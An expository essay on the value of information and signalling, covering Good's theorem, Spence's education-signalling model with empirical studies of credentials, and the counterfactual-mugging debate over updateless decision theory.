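# Whether an agent should account for what its actions reveal to others

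## What information is worth, and how an observer learns from an action

A choice has direct effects, and it is also evidence about the person who made it. When a house buyer raises her offer within an hour of a refusal, she comes closer to owning the house, but she also shows the seller how much she wants it, and the seller may then hold out for more. Decision theory, which studies choice by a single agent, covers the direct effects in detail. Research on the evidence comes mostly from game theory, which studies agents whose payoffs depend on one another's choices.

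The bidder can ignore what her raise reveals and bid as if nobody will draw conclusions from it. She can consider it one bid at a time, taking as given how sellers interpret a fast raise and deciding whether one is still worth making. Or she can choose a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation she might face, knowing that sellers will interpret her bids in light of that rule. These approaches can recommend different bids. The question is when an agent should let what an action reveals change her choice, and what a piece of information is worth to her if others can see her use it.

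### Information for an agent nobody watches

The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from being able to choose after learning something, compared with choosing without it. (An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.)

Suppose a bet pays +10 or −6 with equal chance, and the agent may decline it. Without more information, she takes it, because it pays 2 on average and declining gives 0. If she learns the outcome before choosing, she takes the bet when it will win and declines when it will lose, which gives her 5 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 3, the difference between 5 and 2. The gain comes entirely from avoiding losing bets, so an agent who could not decline would gain nothing from knowing the outcome.

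A tip from someone who is right three times in four is worth less. After a good tip the bet is worth 6 on average. After a bad tip it is worth −2, so she declines. She averages 3, and the tip is worth 1. If the tipster is right only 60 per cent of the time, his tip is worth nothing, because information has value only if it might change what she does. Even after a bad tip the bet is still worth 0.4 on average, so she takes it whatever he says.

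Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives the general definition. Let $V(\mu)$ be the highest expected payoff the agent can reach when her beliefs are $\mu$. The value of information is the average of $V$ over the beliefs she might end up with, minus $V$ at her starting beliefs. It therefore depends on her options as well as on the news. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor can put an injured hand in a cast or leave it alone, and she thinks a sprain and a break are equally likely. Any relevant news helps her. If she also has a cautious third treatment that is tolerable in either case, small pieces of news become worthless, because she would prescribe that treatment anyway.

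In none of these cases did free information leave the agent worse off in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note of 1967, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, that for a lone decision-maker it never does. The proof takes a few lines, here in the order that Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, follows. Write $p(h,e)$ for the probability that the world is in state $h$ and the agent observes $e$, and $u(a,h)$ for the payoff of act $a$ in state $h$. An agent who looks first can pick the best act separately for each observation. An agent who chooses blind must pick one act for all of them. So Good needed to show that

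$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_h p(h,e)\,u(a,h)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_e \sum_h p(h,e)\,u(a,h).$$

The left side is the expected payoff of looking first, and the right side is that of choosing without looking. For each observation, the left side uses an act at least as good as the one chosen on the right, so its total is at least as large. The two sides are equal only if some single act is best whatever she observes. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this step to taxation: if each American state gets the tax regime that yields it the most income, national income cannot be lower than under the best uniform regime.

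The idea is older than Good's note. Torsell finds versions of it in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used, put the intuition this way: "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). The theorem concerns expectations, so a tip can still mislead in a particular case.

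It also holds only if the information takes no money, time or attention to acquire and use. The agent must also be certain that she will update by conditionalization, which means that her new probabilities equal her old ones conditional on what she has learned, and that she will then choose accordingly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody should be certain of this about herself, and that an agent who allows for some chance of mishandling the information can be right to refuse it.

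Ahmed and Salow challenge a different condition, that the agent can tell exactly what she has observed. In their example, she glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. If the hand points to 53, she learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so her evidence favours "even" when the true number is odd, and likewise favours "odd" when it is even. If somebody will sell her a bet on odd or on even, she does better not to look. Ahmed and Salow admit that the case depends on a disputed view of perception, on which she can have evidence without knowing what it is.

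For an agent among other agents, the most important condition is that learning must change nothing else in the world. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment. He checks that it's dry by striking it, which uses it up.

### When another player knows what the agent knows

Other people respond to what they think an agent knows. In a small game from Martin Osborne's textbook on game theory, that response makes free information harmful. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses T or B while player 2 chooses L, M or R, and neither sees the other's choice. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's. Osborne uses a variable for one small number in the payoffs, which is set to 0.1 here.

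| State and player 1's choice | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither player knows the state. If player 1 chooses B, player 2 gets 2 from L and an average of 1.5 from M or R. If player 1 chooses T, L is again the best reply, giving player 2 0.2 rather than an average of 0.15. So player 2 chooses L. Player 1 can work this out and chooses B, and both get 2.

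Now suppose player 2 learns the state, and player 1 knows that she has learned it. Whatever player 1 does, R pays her more than L in state 1, and M pays her more than L in state 2, so she will never choose L. B gives player 1 nothing unless player 2 chooses L, so player 1 switches to T and gets 1. Player 2 gets 0.3, which means she loses most of her payoff by receiving free and relevant information. The University of Helsinki's *Game theory lecture 6* (2012) works through the same two situations in general terms, and the ranking holds for any value of Osborne's small number between 0 and one half.

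She can't ignore the information, even though Savage said she could, because player 1 would not believe her. Player 1 would be right, since L is no longer in her interest once she knows the state. According to the teaching site Game Theory 101, the general reason is that ignorance can make a cooperative choice credible, and private information can destroy that credibility.

Learning the state hurts player 2 only because player 1 knows she has learned it. If she learned it in secret, player 1 would still choose B and she would collect 3, a gain of 1 rather than a loss of 1.7. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of slides from a summer school on imprecise probability, likewise specifies that both players prefer that player 2 not learn the state if player 1 would know of it. Similarly, a person can end up worse off by looking up the cost of a favour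 while the friend who asked for it is watching.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, disputed that information itself does the damage, objecting that comparisons of this kind are between two different games. He placed both situations inside one larger game and showed that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information improves. (An equilibrium is a set of policies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing only their own policy and the beliefs fit the policies.) This seems right, and it fits the calculation for the secret version. But it doesn't protect player 2 in the open version, because player 1's information changes there too, as player 1 learns that player 2 is informed.

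Player 2 would benefit from commitment, the ability to bind oneself to a policy before learning one's situation, in a way observers can rely on. If she commits to L in both states, she gets 2 again. Savage's argument then applies again, because she can ignore the information and have player 1 believe that she will. She can do even better by committing to choose L slightly more than half the time, and otherwise whichever of M and R gives her the higher payoff in the actual state. B still gives player 1 slightly more than the 1 that T gives, so player 1 stays with B, and player 2 averages almost 2.5. Learning the state openly therefore lowers her payoff by 1.7 if she cannot commit and raises it by nearly 0.5 if she can.

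### What an action reveals

Player 1 knew that player 2 was informed but never saw her act. More often the observer sees an action and works backwards from it. The private fact the observer would like to infer, such as the agent's knowledge, ability, aims or situation, is the agent's type. Before the action the observer has a prior, a probability for each type. Afterwards he has a posterior, which Bayes' rule supplies:

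$$P(t\mid a)=\frac{p(t)\,\sigma(a\mid t)}{\sum_{t'}p(t')\,\sigma(a\mid t')}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the prior probability of type $t$, and $\sigma(a\mid t)$ is the probability that type $t$ takes action $a$. After seeing $a$, the observer assigns each type a probability proportional to $p(t)\,\sigma(a\mid t)$. The denominator only makes these probabilities add up to one.

In the house example, suppose half of all bidders are keen and half are lukewarm, and that 90 per cent of keen bidders raise within the hour, against 30 per cent of lukewarm ones. A seller who sees a raise that fast should put the chance that the bidder is keen at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. If keen bidders behaved the same way but 90 per cent of lukewarm bidders also raised within the hour, the chance would stay at 50 per cent. If no lukewarm bidders did, the seller could be certain that the bidder was keen.

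What an action reveals depends on what the agent would have done in other situations, so an observer cannot work it out from the action alone. If a bidder changes what she would do when she is only mildly interested, and sellers know about the change, they will infer something different from a raise she makes when she is keen. This is the reason to consider an agent's whole policy.

Waiting is also evidence: with the original figures, a bidder who does not raise within the hour has only a 12.5 per cent chance of being keen. Sixty per cent of bidders raise and forty per cent wait, so the weighted average of 75 and 12.5 is 50, the prior. For any figures, if an observer knows the policy and applies Bayes' rule, his beliefs after seeing the action will on average equal his prior. An agent can therefore choose a policy that moves his beliefs a lot or hardly at all, but no policy moves them in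 her favour whichever action she takes.

### Adding the two effects together

In economics, the usual model of how an observer learns from an action is a signalling game. *Signaling Games*, from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, describes its stages. First, the agent's type is drawn at random. The agent learns its type and acts. The observer sees the action but not the type, and responds. Both then receive their payoffs. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, rank the use of signalling games to study markets among the most important applications of game theory to microeconomics.

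In such a game an action $a$ by type $t$ has the total value

$$d(a,t)+v(\mu_a),$$

where $d$ is the direct payoff, what the action yields apart from anything observers infer from it, and $v(\mu_a)$ is what the observer's response is worth to the agent when the action has left the observer with beliefs $\mu_a$. Splitting the value into a sum is a simplification. In Osborne's game, for instance, player 1's response changes what each of player 2's actions earns, so the two parts do not come apart so cleanly. Where they do, the sum makes it easy to compare the ways of treating what an action reveals.

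Suppose a broker bids for many buyers, half of them keen and half lukewarm. Raising a bid quickly has a direct payoff of 3 for a keen buyer, who is then less likely to lose the house, and −1 for a lukewarm buyer, who commits too soon. Waiting has a direct payoff of 0. If the seller is more than 60 per cent sure that the buyer is keen, the seller holds out for a higher price, which lowers the buyer's payoff by 8.

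If a broker ignores what his bids reveal, he raises the bid for keen clients and waits for lukewarm ones. Sellers soon take every raise as proof that the client is keen. Each keen client ends up with 3 − 8 = −5, and the average over all clients is −2.5.

A broker who chooses each act separately treats the sellers' interpretation of it as fixed. Sellers now take a raise as a sign that the client is keen, so a raise would cost a keen client 5 on balance, and the broker waits. He also waits when the client is lukewarm. Sellers therefore learn nothing from the waiting, still put the chance that the client is keen at 50 per cent, and ask for nothing extra. The average gain is 0. This is an equilibrium because neither kind of client would gain from a raise that sellers took as a sign of keenness.

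Types separate when they act differently and so reveal themselves, as the first broker's clients do, and pool when they act alike and reveal nothing, as the second broker's clients do. Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, states that the observer is certain of the type after seeing an action in a separating equilibrium, and still holds his prior belief after seeing the shared action in a pooling equilibrium.

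Bayes' rule can't determine what an observer should believe after an action that no type takes, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. Signalling games often have many equilibria for this reason (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2024). In another equilibrium of the broker's game, he raises for every client because sellers would take waiting as a sign of keenness. Lukewarm clients accept −1 to avoid −8, and the average payoff is 1. The belief that supports this equilibrium is strange, because a keen client gets 3 from raising and has no possible reason to wait. Game theorists exclude such cases with further conditions on beliefs, called refinements.

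The broker can do better than either equilibrium by committing in advance to raise for every keen client and for two-thirds of the lukewarm ones. A seller who sees a raise then puts the chance that the client is keen at exactly 60 per cent, which isn't enough to make him hold out. Keen clients get 3, the lukewarm clients for whom the broker raises lose 1, and the average is about 1.17. The commitment is necessary because the broker would always rather wait when a client is lukewarm, which saves that client the 1. If sellers suspect that he does this, they again take a raise as proof that the client is keen, and he goes back to waiting for everyone. To make them believe his commitment, he needs a bidding rule that they can check or a record long enough for them to trust.

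A broker who commits to a policy does not always do best by disguising which clients are keen. The two-thirds figure depends on the point at which sellers change their behaviour, and the general rule for how much to reveal belongs with the discussion of using a secret repeatedly. Suppose instead that sellers had no such threshold, and that every client paid 8 times the seller's probability that the client was keen. Those probabilities average 50 per cent under any policy the sellers understand, so clients pay 4 on average whatever the broker does. He then does best by considering only direct payoffs, raising for keen clients and waiting for the rest, as if nobody were watching. That averages −2.5, while waiting for everyone averages −4. He still has to bind himself to this policy, because any individual keen client would be better off if the broker waited and let him pass for lukewarm.

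## Paying to be seen as able: education as a signal

The broker's keen clients wanted sellers to think they were lukewarm, but able workers want employers to know they are able. They can't simply say so, because less able workers would say the same. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence showed how a costly action can convince employers when a claim cannot, using education as his main example. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited this result in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) when explaining why Spence shared that year's economics prize.

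Employers in Spence's model cannot see how productive an applicant is before they hire her, and may not find out for some time. They do see her education, which she can change at a cost. Of the two types of worker, the less able produce 1 and the more able produce 2. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker 0.5, counting time and effort as well as fees. Employers pay each worker what they expect her to produce.

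In this example, education adds nothing to anyone's output. Real education surely adds something, but leaving that out means that any return to education in the model comes from what it reveals about the worker. Its only direct effect on her payoff is its cost, so a worker of any type who ignored what education reveals would buy none.

### When education separates the types

Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least $y^*$ units of education is able and that anyone with less is not. They pay 2 to workers who reach $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else. Workers then buy either $y^*$ units or none, because any other amount adds cost without adding pay.

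A less able worker nets $2-y^*$ if she buys the education and 1 if she doesn't. An able worker nets $2-y^*/2$ or 1. The types separate if the less able prefer to stay out and the able prefer to buy:

$$1>2-y^*\quad\text{and}\quad 2-\frac{y^*}{2}>1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1<y^*<2.$$

If the required level is 1.5, for instance, an able worker nets 1.25 by meeting it, while a less able worker would net only 0.5. Only able workers therefore meet it, and employers see their beliefs confirmed with each new hire. At a level of exactly 1, less able workers are indifferent between meeting it and not. If they don't meet it when indifferent, 1 is the lowest level that separates the two types.

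Education is a credible signal because it costs able workers less than it costs others. Both groups gain the same 1 in pay when employers take them for able. If a unit of education also cost both groups 1, both would buy it when employers required less than one unit and neither would when they required more, so employers would learn nothing from it. Spence adds that a difference in cost is necessary but not sufficient. If schools sold education only in amounts of one unit or three, three units would cost the able more than they gained, and one unit would not reliably keep the less able out. A qualification can also signal ability for one kind of job but not another, since the people who find it easy to obtain may be good at only one of them.

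### What the signal costs

At the lowest level of education that separates the two groups, able workers net 1.5 and less able workers get 1. If nobody could signal, employers could not tell workers apart and would pay everyone the average product, which depends on the share of workers who are able.

| Share of workers who are able | Everyone's pay without signalling | Less able worker's pay at level 1 | Able worker's net pay at level 1 |
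|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 1 | 1.5 |

The less able always lose when education is used as a signal. The able gain if they are a minority of the workforce and lose if they are a majority. If the required level of education is above 1, they must be a smaller minority to gain. Education doesn't change output, so workers as a group lose exactly what the able spend on it.

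Signalling can persist even when nearly everyone is able, because the conditions for separation do not depend on the share of able workers. If 99 per cent are able and the average product is 1.99, able workers can still be stuck with 1.5 after the cost of education.

Spence writes that "no one is acting irrationally as an individual." An able worker who skipped education on her own would save 0.5, but employers would infer from what other workers do that she is less able, and would pay her 1. She could get the average wage only if everybody skipped education.

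Choosing a policy in advance, before she knows her own ability, doesn't help her either. The broker could change what sellers inferred because he bid for many buyers and sellers were interpreting his policy, but one worker among thousands has almost no influence on what employers infer. If she binds herself never to buy education, she gets 1 whatever her ability turns out to be. Workers would do better if they all bound themselves to that policy. If $p$ is the share who are able, each worker could then expect $1+p$, compared with $1+0.5p$ when able workers signal by buying education at level 1.

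One good reply to the charge of waste, which Spence considers, is that employers who know which workers are able can put people in the right jobs. If an able worker produces over 0.5 more when employers know where to place her, her education at level 1 is worth its cost. *Reconsidering Spence* (Perri, 2014) examines a version of the model with such gains and finds that the share of able workers affects whether the market ends up with efficient signalling, inefficient signalling or pooling. But the reply justifies only the lowest level of education that separates the types, because raising the requirement from 1 to 1.9 costs each able worker another 0.45 without improving the sorting.

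### Too many equilibria

Any requirement between 1 and 2 can persist, and the model so far doesn't determine which one a market will settle on. In an example from Spence, men and women have the same abilities and the same costs of education. If employers consider sex as well as education, the requirement could settle at 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. An able man then nets 1.45 and an equally able woman 1.05, even though employers aren't prejudiced and their beliefs fit what they observe.

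Pooling is also possible. Suppose 60 per cent of workers are able, and employers assume that anyone with less than half a unit of education is less able. Everyone then buys half a unit. Employers pay everyone 1.6, and even a less able worker nets 1.1, more than the 1 she would get without it. Employers learn nothing about ability from the requirement, but every worker does better by meeting it. In another equilibrium, nobody buys any education, and employers again pay everyone 1.6 and would not treat less than 0.8 units as evidence of ability.

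The intuitive criterion, the best known of the refinements that Cho and Kreps proposed in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), limits what observers may believe about actions that nobody takes in equilibrium. In the version given in a teaching handout, *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), an equilibrium fails if some type would gain from an unexpected action as long as observers recognised the type, and no other type could gain from that action whatever observers believed.

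Suppose the required level of education is 1.5 units, at which able workers net 1.25 and less able workers get 1, and an applicant has only 1.2 units. A less able worker could not gain by choosing 1.2, because she would net only 0.8 even if employers took her for able. An able worker would net 1.4 if employers recognised her ability. Employers should therefore conclude that the applicant is able and pay her 2, so the requirement of 1.5 cannot last. The same argument rules out every requirement above 1, but not 1 itself, because an applicant with 0.9 units might be a less able worker hoping to net 1.1.

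The pooling equilibria also fail the criterion. Suppose everyone earns 1.6 with no education. With half a unit of education, a less able worker could net at most 1.5 and an able worker 1.75, so employers should take it as proof of ability. The only outcome left is the one in which able workers get the least education that separates them from the less able, which economists call the Riley outcome after John Riley. In this example both types prefer the pool, because under the Riley outcome able workers net 1.5 and less able workers net 1. The pool fails the criterion even if 99 per cent of workers are able.

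It also requires a lot from employers. When they meet an applicant with 1.2 units in a market where everyone else has 1.5 or none, they have to know what education costs each type and what each already earns, then work out the most each could gain from such an odd choice. They also have to assume that the applicant made the same calculation, rather than stopping early because of illness or lack of money.

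Employers who reason this carefully should probably reason further. If half a unit of education proves ability, all the able workers will buy it, and employers will cut the pay of workers without education from 1.6 to 1. A less able worker will then want half a unit too, because she would net 1.5 with it and only 1 without it. Half a unit will therefore no longer prove ability, which contradicts the assumption behind the argument against the pool.

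Eső and Schummer (2008), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, defend the Riley outcome as the only one safe from deviations that have an unambiguous interpretation. With two types, their test involves much the same calculation, so it doesn't remove this difficulty. Perri also considers a rival standard, the undefeated equilibrium, under which observers interpret an unexpected action by looking for another equilibrium in which people take it. Under that standard, the workers in Spence's example can pool when most of them are able, but they signal when few are.

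In another approach, mentioned in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides, observers learn from experience what unusual actions mean. The employers in Spence's model learn in a simple way, by adjusting their offers after seeing what their hires produce. If a few people stop at 1.2 units of education for their own reasons and prove able, employers can lower the requirement without knowing why those people stopped there. Whether the requirement falls all the way to 1 depends on who happens to experiment. The lowest separating level is therefore a reasonable prediction for markets with experienced employers, but it needn't hold everywhere.

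### Whether credentials pay for what they reveal

Outside the model, education can raise pay both by revealing ability and by adding to it. To separate the two effects, economists compare people with the same knowledge but different credentials, or people with the same credential who studied different amounts.

Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, compared people with the same test scores. Americans who left high school early can earn an equivalent certificate by passing the GED, a set of five tests. States set their own pass marks, so in 1990 the same scores earned a certificate in some states but not in others. The researchers had the scores of about 80,000 people aged 16 to 21 who took the tests that year, and Social Security data on their 1995 earnings.

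In one comparison, low-scoring white candidates in states where they passed went on to earn an average of $9,628, compared with $7,849 for those in states where the same scores failed. Part of that $1,779 gap might reflect higher wages in the first group of states, but among white candidates whose scores passed everywhere, the gap between the same states was only $305. Subtracting this leaves an estimated effect of passing of $1,473 after rounding, or about 19 per cent of earnings. A comparison with a different set of low-standard states gave $1,531. A third gave $907, which Tyler and colleagues treat as a lower bound because some people in its comparison group passed the tests later.

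The same calculations for minority candidates gave −$1,357, $231 and −$67, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero, which the researchers call a puzzle. The timing is also odd. Employers know least about a worker when they hire her, so a signal should raise her pay at once and matter less as they watch her work. In the first comparison, white certificate holders earned less than the others for two years and pulled ahead only later. Tyler and colleagues allow that the certificate may get people into jobs that train them, which could explain the delay. All these estimates are for people who barely passed, and a stronger candidate might gain less.

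Lofstrom and Tyler (2008), in *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, found no effect in Texas, which raised its pass mark in 1997. They compared people who had earned a certificate before the change with people who got the same scores afterwards and failed. They suggest that the old Texas standard may have been too low for too long. This fits Spence's model, in which a level that less able people can easily reach does not signal ability. But about half of the white candidates from low-standard states used in the earlier estimate of $1,531 were also from Texas, so a low standard can't be the whole explanation unless employers lost respect for the certificate during the 1990s.

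In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, Clark and Martorell (2014) studied the ordinary diploma, which they call "essentially a piece of paper" that cannot make anyone more productive. In some states students must pass an exit exam to receive one. Those who barely pass and those who barely fail have nearly the same skills, so a jump in later earnings at the pass mark would measure the diploma's value as a signal. They found little evidence of a jump in data from Texas and Florida. In their 2010 working paper of the same title, they estimated the gain at no more than about 5 or 6 per cent.

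The findings of a large effect for the GED and almost none for the diploma could both be correct. Employers often know little about someone who left school early, and the certificate may be the main thing that distinguishes her from other dropouts. A student who narrowly fails an exit exam may have completed every year of school, and employers can see that from her application, so the diploma adds little. This explanation is a conjecture, and differences in method could account for some of the gap between the findings. Tyler and colleagues have to assume that low scorers and high scorers would show the same wage differences between states if all of them held certificates. Clark and Martorell compare students just either side of a pass mark, which requires a weaker assumption and makes their result more secure. But their result concerns only the diploma itself, and completing twelve years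 of school could still be a strong signal.

Arteaga (2018), in *The effect of human capital on earnings*, studied a change in what students learned for the same degree. In 2006 the Universidad de los Andes, the top university in Colombia, cut the coursework for its economics degree by 20 per cent and for its business degree by 14 per cent. It had a limited number of places and filled them by exam score, so the students were as able as before. If the degree only revealed ability, their pay should not have changed. In the 2016 version of the paper, Arteaga found that wages fell by about 16 per cent for economics graduates and 12 per cent for business graduates, relative to the wages of graduates from other leading Colombian universities.

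After Los Andes introduced a lighter curriculum, employers said they had noticed the change through their recruitment tests. A Los Andes graduate's chance of getting a job at the central bank fell by 17 percentage points. Pay fell by about as much for students who had enrolled before the reform and finished under the new curriculum as for those who enrolled after it. This suggests that, even if the lighter degree attracted weaker students in ways that exam scores missed, that was not the whole explanation.

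Arteaga concludes that a college degree must do more than signal ability. This is compatible with the GED findings because her study measures what the lost coursework was worth, while the American studies measure what a credential is worth when skills are held constant. Admission to Los Andes was as selective after the cut as before, so any pay that graduates received for having got in would have stayed the same, and her comparison could not detect it.

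*The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (2024) reports a more recent experiment with more than 800,000 people who had completed courses on the online platform Coursera, mostly in developing countries and without college degrees. The researchers encouraged a random group to share their certificates online and made it easier to do so. A year later they collected data from about 40,000 LinkedIn profiles. People in the encouraged group were 6 per cent more likely to report a new job, and the number of jobs related to their certificates was 8 per cent higher. The effect was larger for LinkedIn users whose job prospects had been poorer, as one would expect if a credential matters most when employers have little other information about an applicant.

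Since both groups had done the coursework, learning can't explain the difference. The encouragement may have led some people to update their profiles with jobs they would have found anyway, which would inflate the estimate. Posting a certificate one already holds takes almost no money or effort, so it is closer to disclosing a provable fact than to signaling in Spence's sense.

None of this research measures the waste in Spence's model. Measuring it would require knowing how much people spend on education beyond what its content is worth to them. The Colombian result suggests that there is less waste than in an example where education teaches nothing. To the extent that education pays because of what it reveals, a worker is right to consider what her schooling reveals, because employers will draw conclusions from it whether or not she thinks about them. If all workers do this, they can all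 end up with less than if none could signal.

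## Showing or hiding a card: when silence is informative

Once many job applicants post their Coursera certificates, employers may wonder about those who don't. Unlike the able workers in Spence's model, someone who already holds proof only has to decide whether to show it. If she doesn't, observers may draw conclusions from that. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant devised a card game in which the only decision is whether to show a card.

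### The game and its arithmetic

Player A draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to player B. B then states a probability $p$ that the card is High. A loses $p^2$ dollars whichever card she holds, so she wants B to think High is unlikely. B loses $p^2$ dollars if the card is Low and $(1-p)^2$ dollars if it is High. They play once, in separate rooms, and can't make side deals. B is very good at working out how A reasons.

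B's losses give him a reason to be honest. If he believes the card is High with probability $m$ and states $p$, he expects to lose

$$(1-m)p^2+m(1-p)^2=(p-m)^2+m(1-m).$$

He can change only the first term on the right, and he makes it zero by stating $p=m$.

Showing a High card would cost A a full dollar, the most she can lose, so she never gains by it. What remains is how often to show Low. Suppose she shows it with probability $q$. B then meets silence whenever the card is High, and also when it is Low and she hides it. By Bayes' rule, his estimate after silence is

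$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+(1-q)/2}=\frac{1}{2-q}.$$

A loses nothing when she shows Low. She stays silent with probability $(2-q)/2$ and then loses the square of B's estimate, so her average loss is

$$\frac{2-q}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{(2-q)^2}=\frac{1}{2(2-q)}.$$

| How often A shows Low | B's estimate after silence | A's average loss with High | A's average loss with Low | A's average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
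| Never | 50% | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Half the time | 67% | $0.44 | $0.22 | $0.33 |
| Always | 100% | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |

A does best by never showing the card. (A summary of the game on the discussion site LessWrong is wrong that A does better on average by always showing Low.) B's estimates average one half under any policy he understands. But because A loses $p^2$ dollars, she loses another 75 cents when his estimate rises from one half to 1 and saves only 25 cents when it falls from one half to 0. If she lost $p$ dollars instead, every policy would cost her 50 cents on average. This is an instance of a more general rule about when hiding is better than revealing, and the rule matters most to an agent who uses a secret repeatedly.

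A's and B's interests are directly opposed. Since an honest B expects to lose $m(1-m)$, the two players' average losses add up to 50 cents whatever policy A follows. B loses 25 cents on average if A never shows the card and nothing if she always shows Low. Learning the card therefore saves B 25 cents on average, all of it at A's expense.

### After A has seen the card

Now suppose A sees that her card is Low. She loses nothing if she shows it. If she hides it, she loses 25 cents even if B expects her never to show a card, and more if he expects her to show Low sometimes. So if she chooses act by act, she shows it.

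B can work this out, so he takes silence as proof of High, and A loses a dollar whenever she draws High. Never showing would be better for her, but it isn't an equilibrium, because a player with Low always gains by showing it. She would have no reason to show it only if silence already proved that the card was Low, but then players with High would stay silent too, so silence couldn't prove Low. If A can't commit to never showing, the only possible result is an average loss of 50 cents.

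Before the draw, A would gladly commit to hiding her card, whichever she drew. This would cost her 25 cents if she drew Low and save her 75 cents if she drew High. But A plays only once, so she can't build up a record as the broker could, and nothing binds her. Should she still hide a Low card because she would have chosen to before seeing it?

### The dispute over counterfactual mugging

Decision theorists have argued about this mostly through a thought experiment that Nesov (2009) introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A being called Omega never lies and can predict what people will do. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you'll never meet Omega again. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

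$$0.5\times 10{,}000-0.5\times 100=4{,}950$$

dollars on average. After the toss, paying only costs you $100.

According to LessWrong, nearly everyone in the debate accepts that if you can commit to paying before the coin toss, you should. They disagree about what to do if you haven't committed. Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it causes, refuse to pay. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what it is evidence for, also refuse, because they have already seen how the coin landed. An evidential decision theorist with a Low card would apparently show it for the same reason, as a question titled *Is EDT correct* points out.

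Wei Dai proposed an alternative, now called updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An updateless agent considers every situation she might have been in, weighted by the probabilities she started with. She asks how all of them would turn out if her way of deciding led her to take a particular act after a particular observation. She includes situations that her observation has ruled out, so with a Low card she still gives the High world a weight of one half. A policy of showing Low loses nothing in the Low world and a dollar in the High world, while a policy of hiding it loses 25 cents in each. She hides the card because her expected loss is then 25 cents instead of 50.

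An updateless agent can still use what she sees to decide what to do, but her observations don't change the weights by which she ranks her policies. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an agent has to predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The best policy is to base each prediction on the balls that are left, as any Bayesian would.

Critics reply that hiding a Low card costs A 25 cents, and that she would get the saving only if the card were High, which she knows it isn't. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this kind of objection to functional decision theory, a closely related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain that nothing like it will happen again. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because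 blackmailers who are good at predicting people mostly leave refusers alone. Schwarz answers that you are already a victim: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

Defenders often argue that agents who follow such policies end up better off. Schwarz thinks that depends on whom one compares. Among players who hold Low, those who show it lose nothing and those who hide it lose 25 cents. Among all players, those who would show Low lose 50 cents on average and those who would hide it lose 25 cents. Schwarz grants that an engineer designing a player before the draw would care about the average over all players, but neither that nor the arithmetic shows that a player who can see her Low card should care about it too.

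Chris Leong and a writer known as Cousin_it tried to get around the objection with a variant that LessWrong calls the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. So an agent can lose real money by not caring what she would have done in other circumstances. But a player who hides a Low card loses 25 cents and gets nothing back, and the variant gives her no reason to accept such a loss.

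### Whether the game is a trap

Some people distrust counterfactual mugging because it depends on a strange being with strange motives. A reader replying to Nesov's post suggested that if Omega might exist, so might a rival that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. Suppose you will meet one or the other, and the chance that it is the rival is $r$. A policy of paying is then worth $4{,}950(1-r)$ dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth $10{,}000r$ dollars. Refusing is better once $r$ exceeds about a third.

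Garrabrant's game avoids this difficulty because B only gives his honest estimate and doesn't reward or punish A for her policy. The conflict between her policy and her act comes from her own wish to keep a secret. This is a good answer to the suspicion of a trick, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, which would be just as strong without one.

Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless theories, raises a different problem. An updateless agent does whatever looks best from her starting beliefs, so she first has to settle which beliefs those are. In the card game, suppose A ranks policies by a starting probability $a$ that the card is High, while B still starts from one half. A then expects to lose 25 cents if she never shows the card and $a$ dollars if she always shows Low, so she hides a Low card only if $a$ is above a quarter. One half is the natural choice for $a$ because the two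 cards are equally likely, but an agent who counted seeing the Low card among her starting beliefs would set $a$ to zero and show it.

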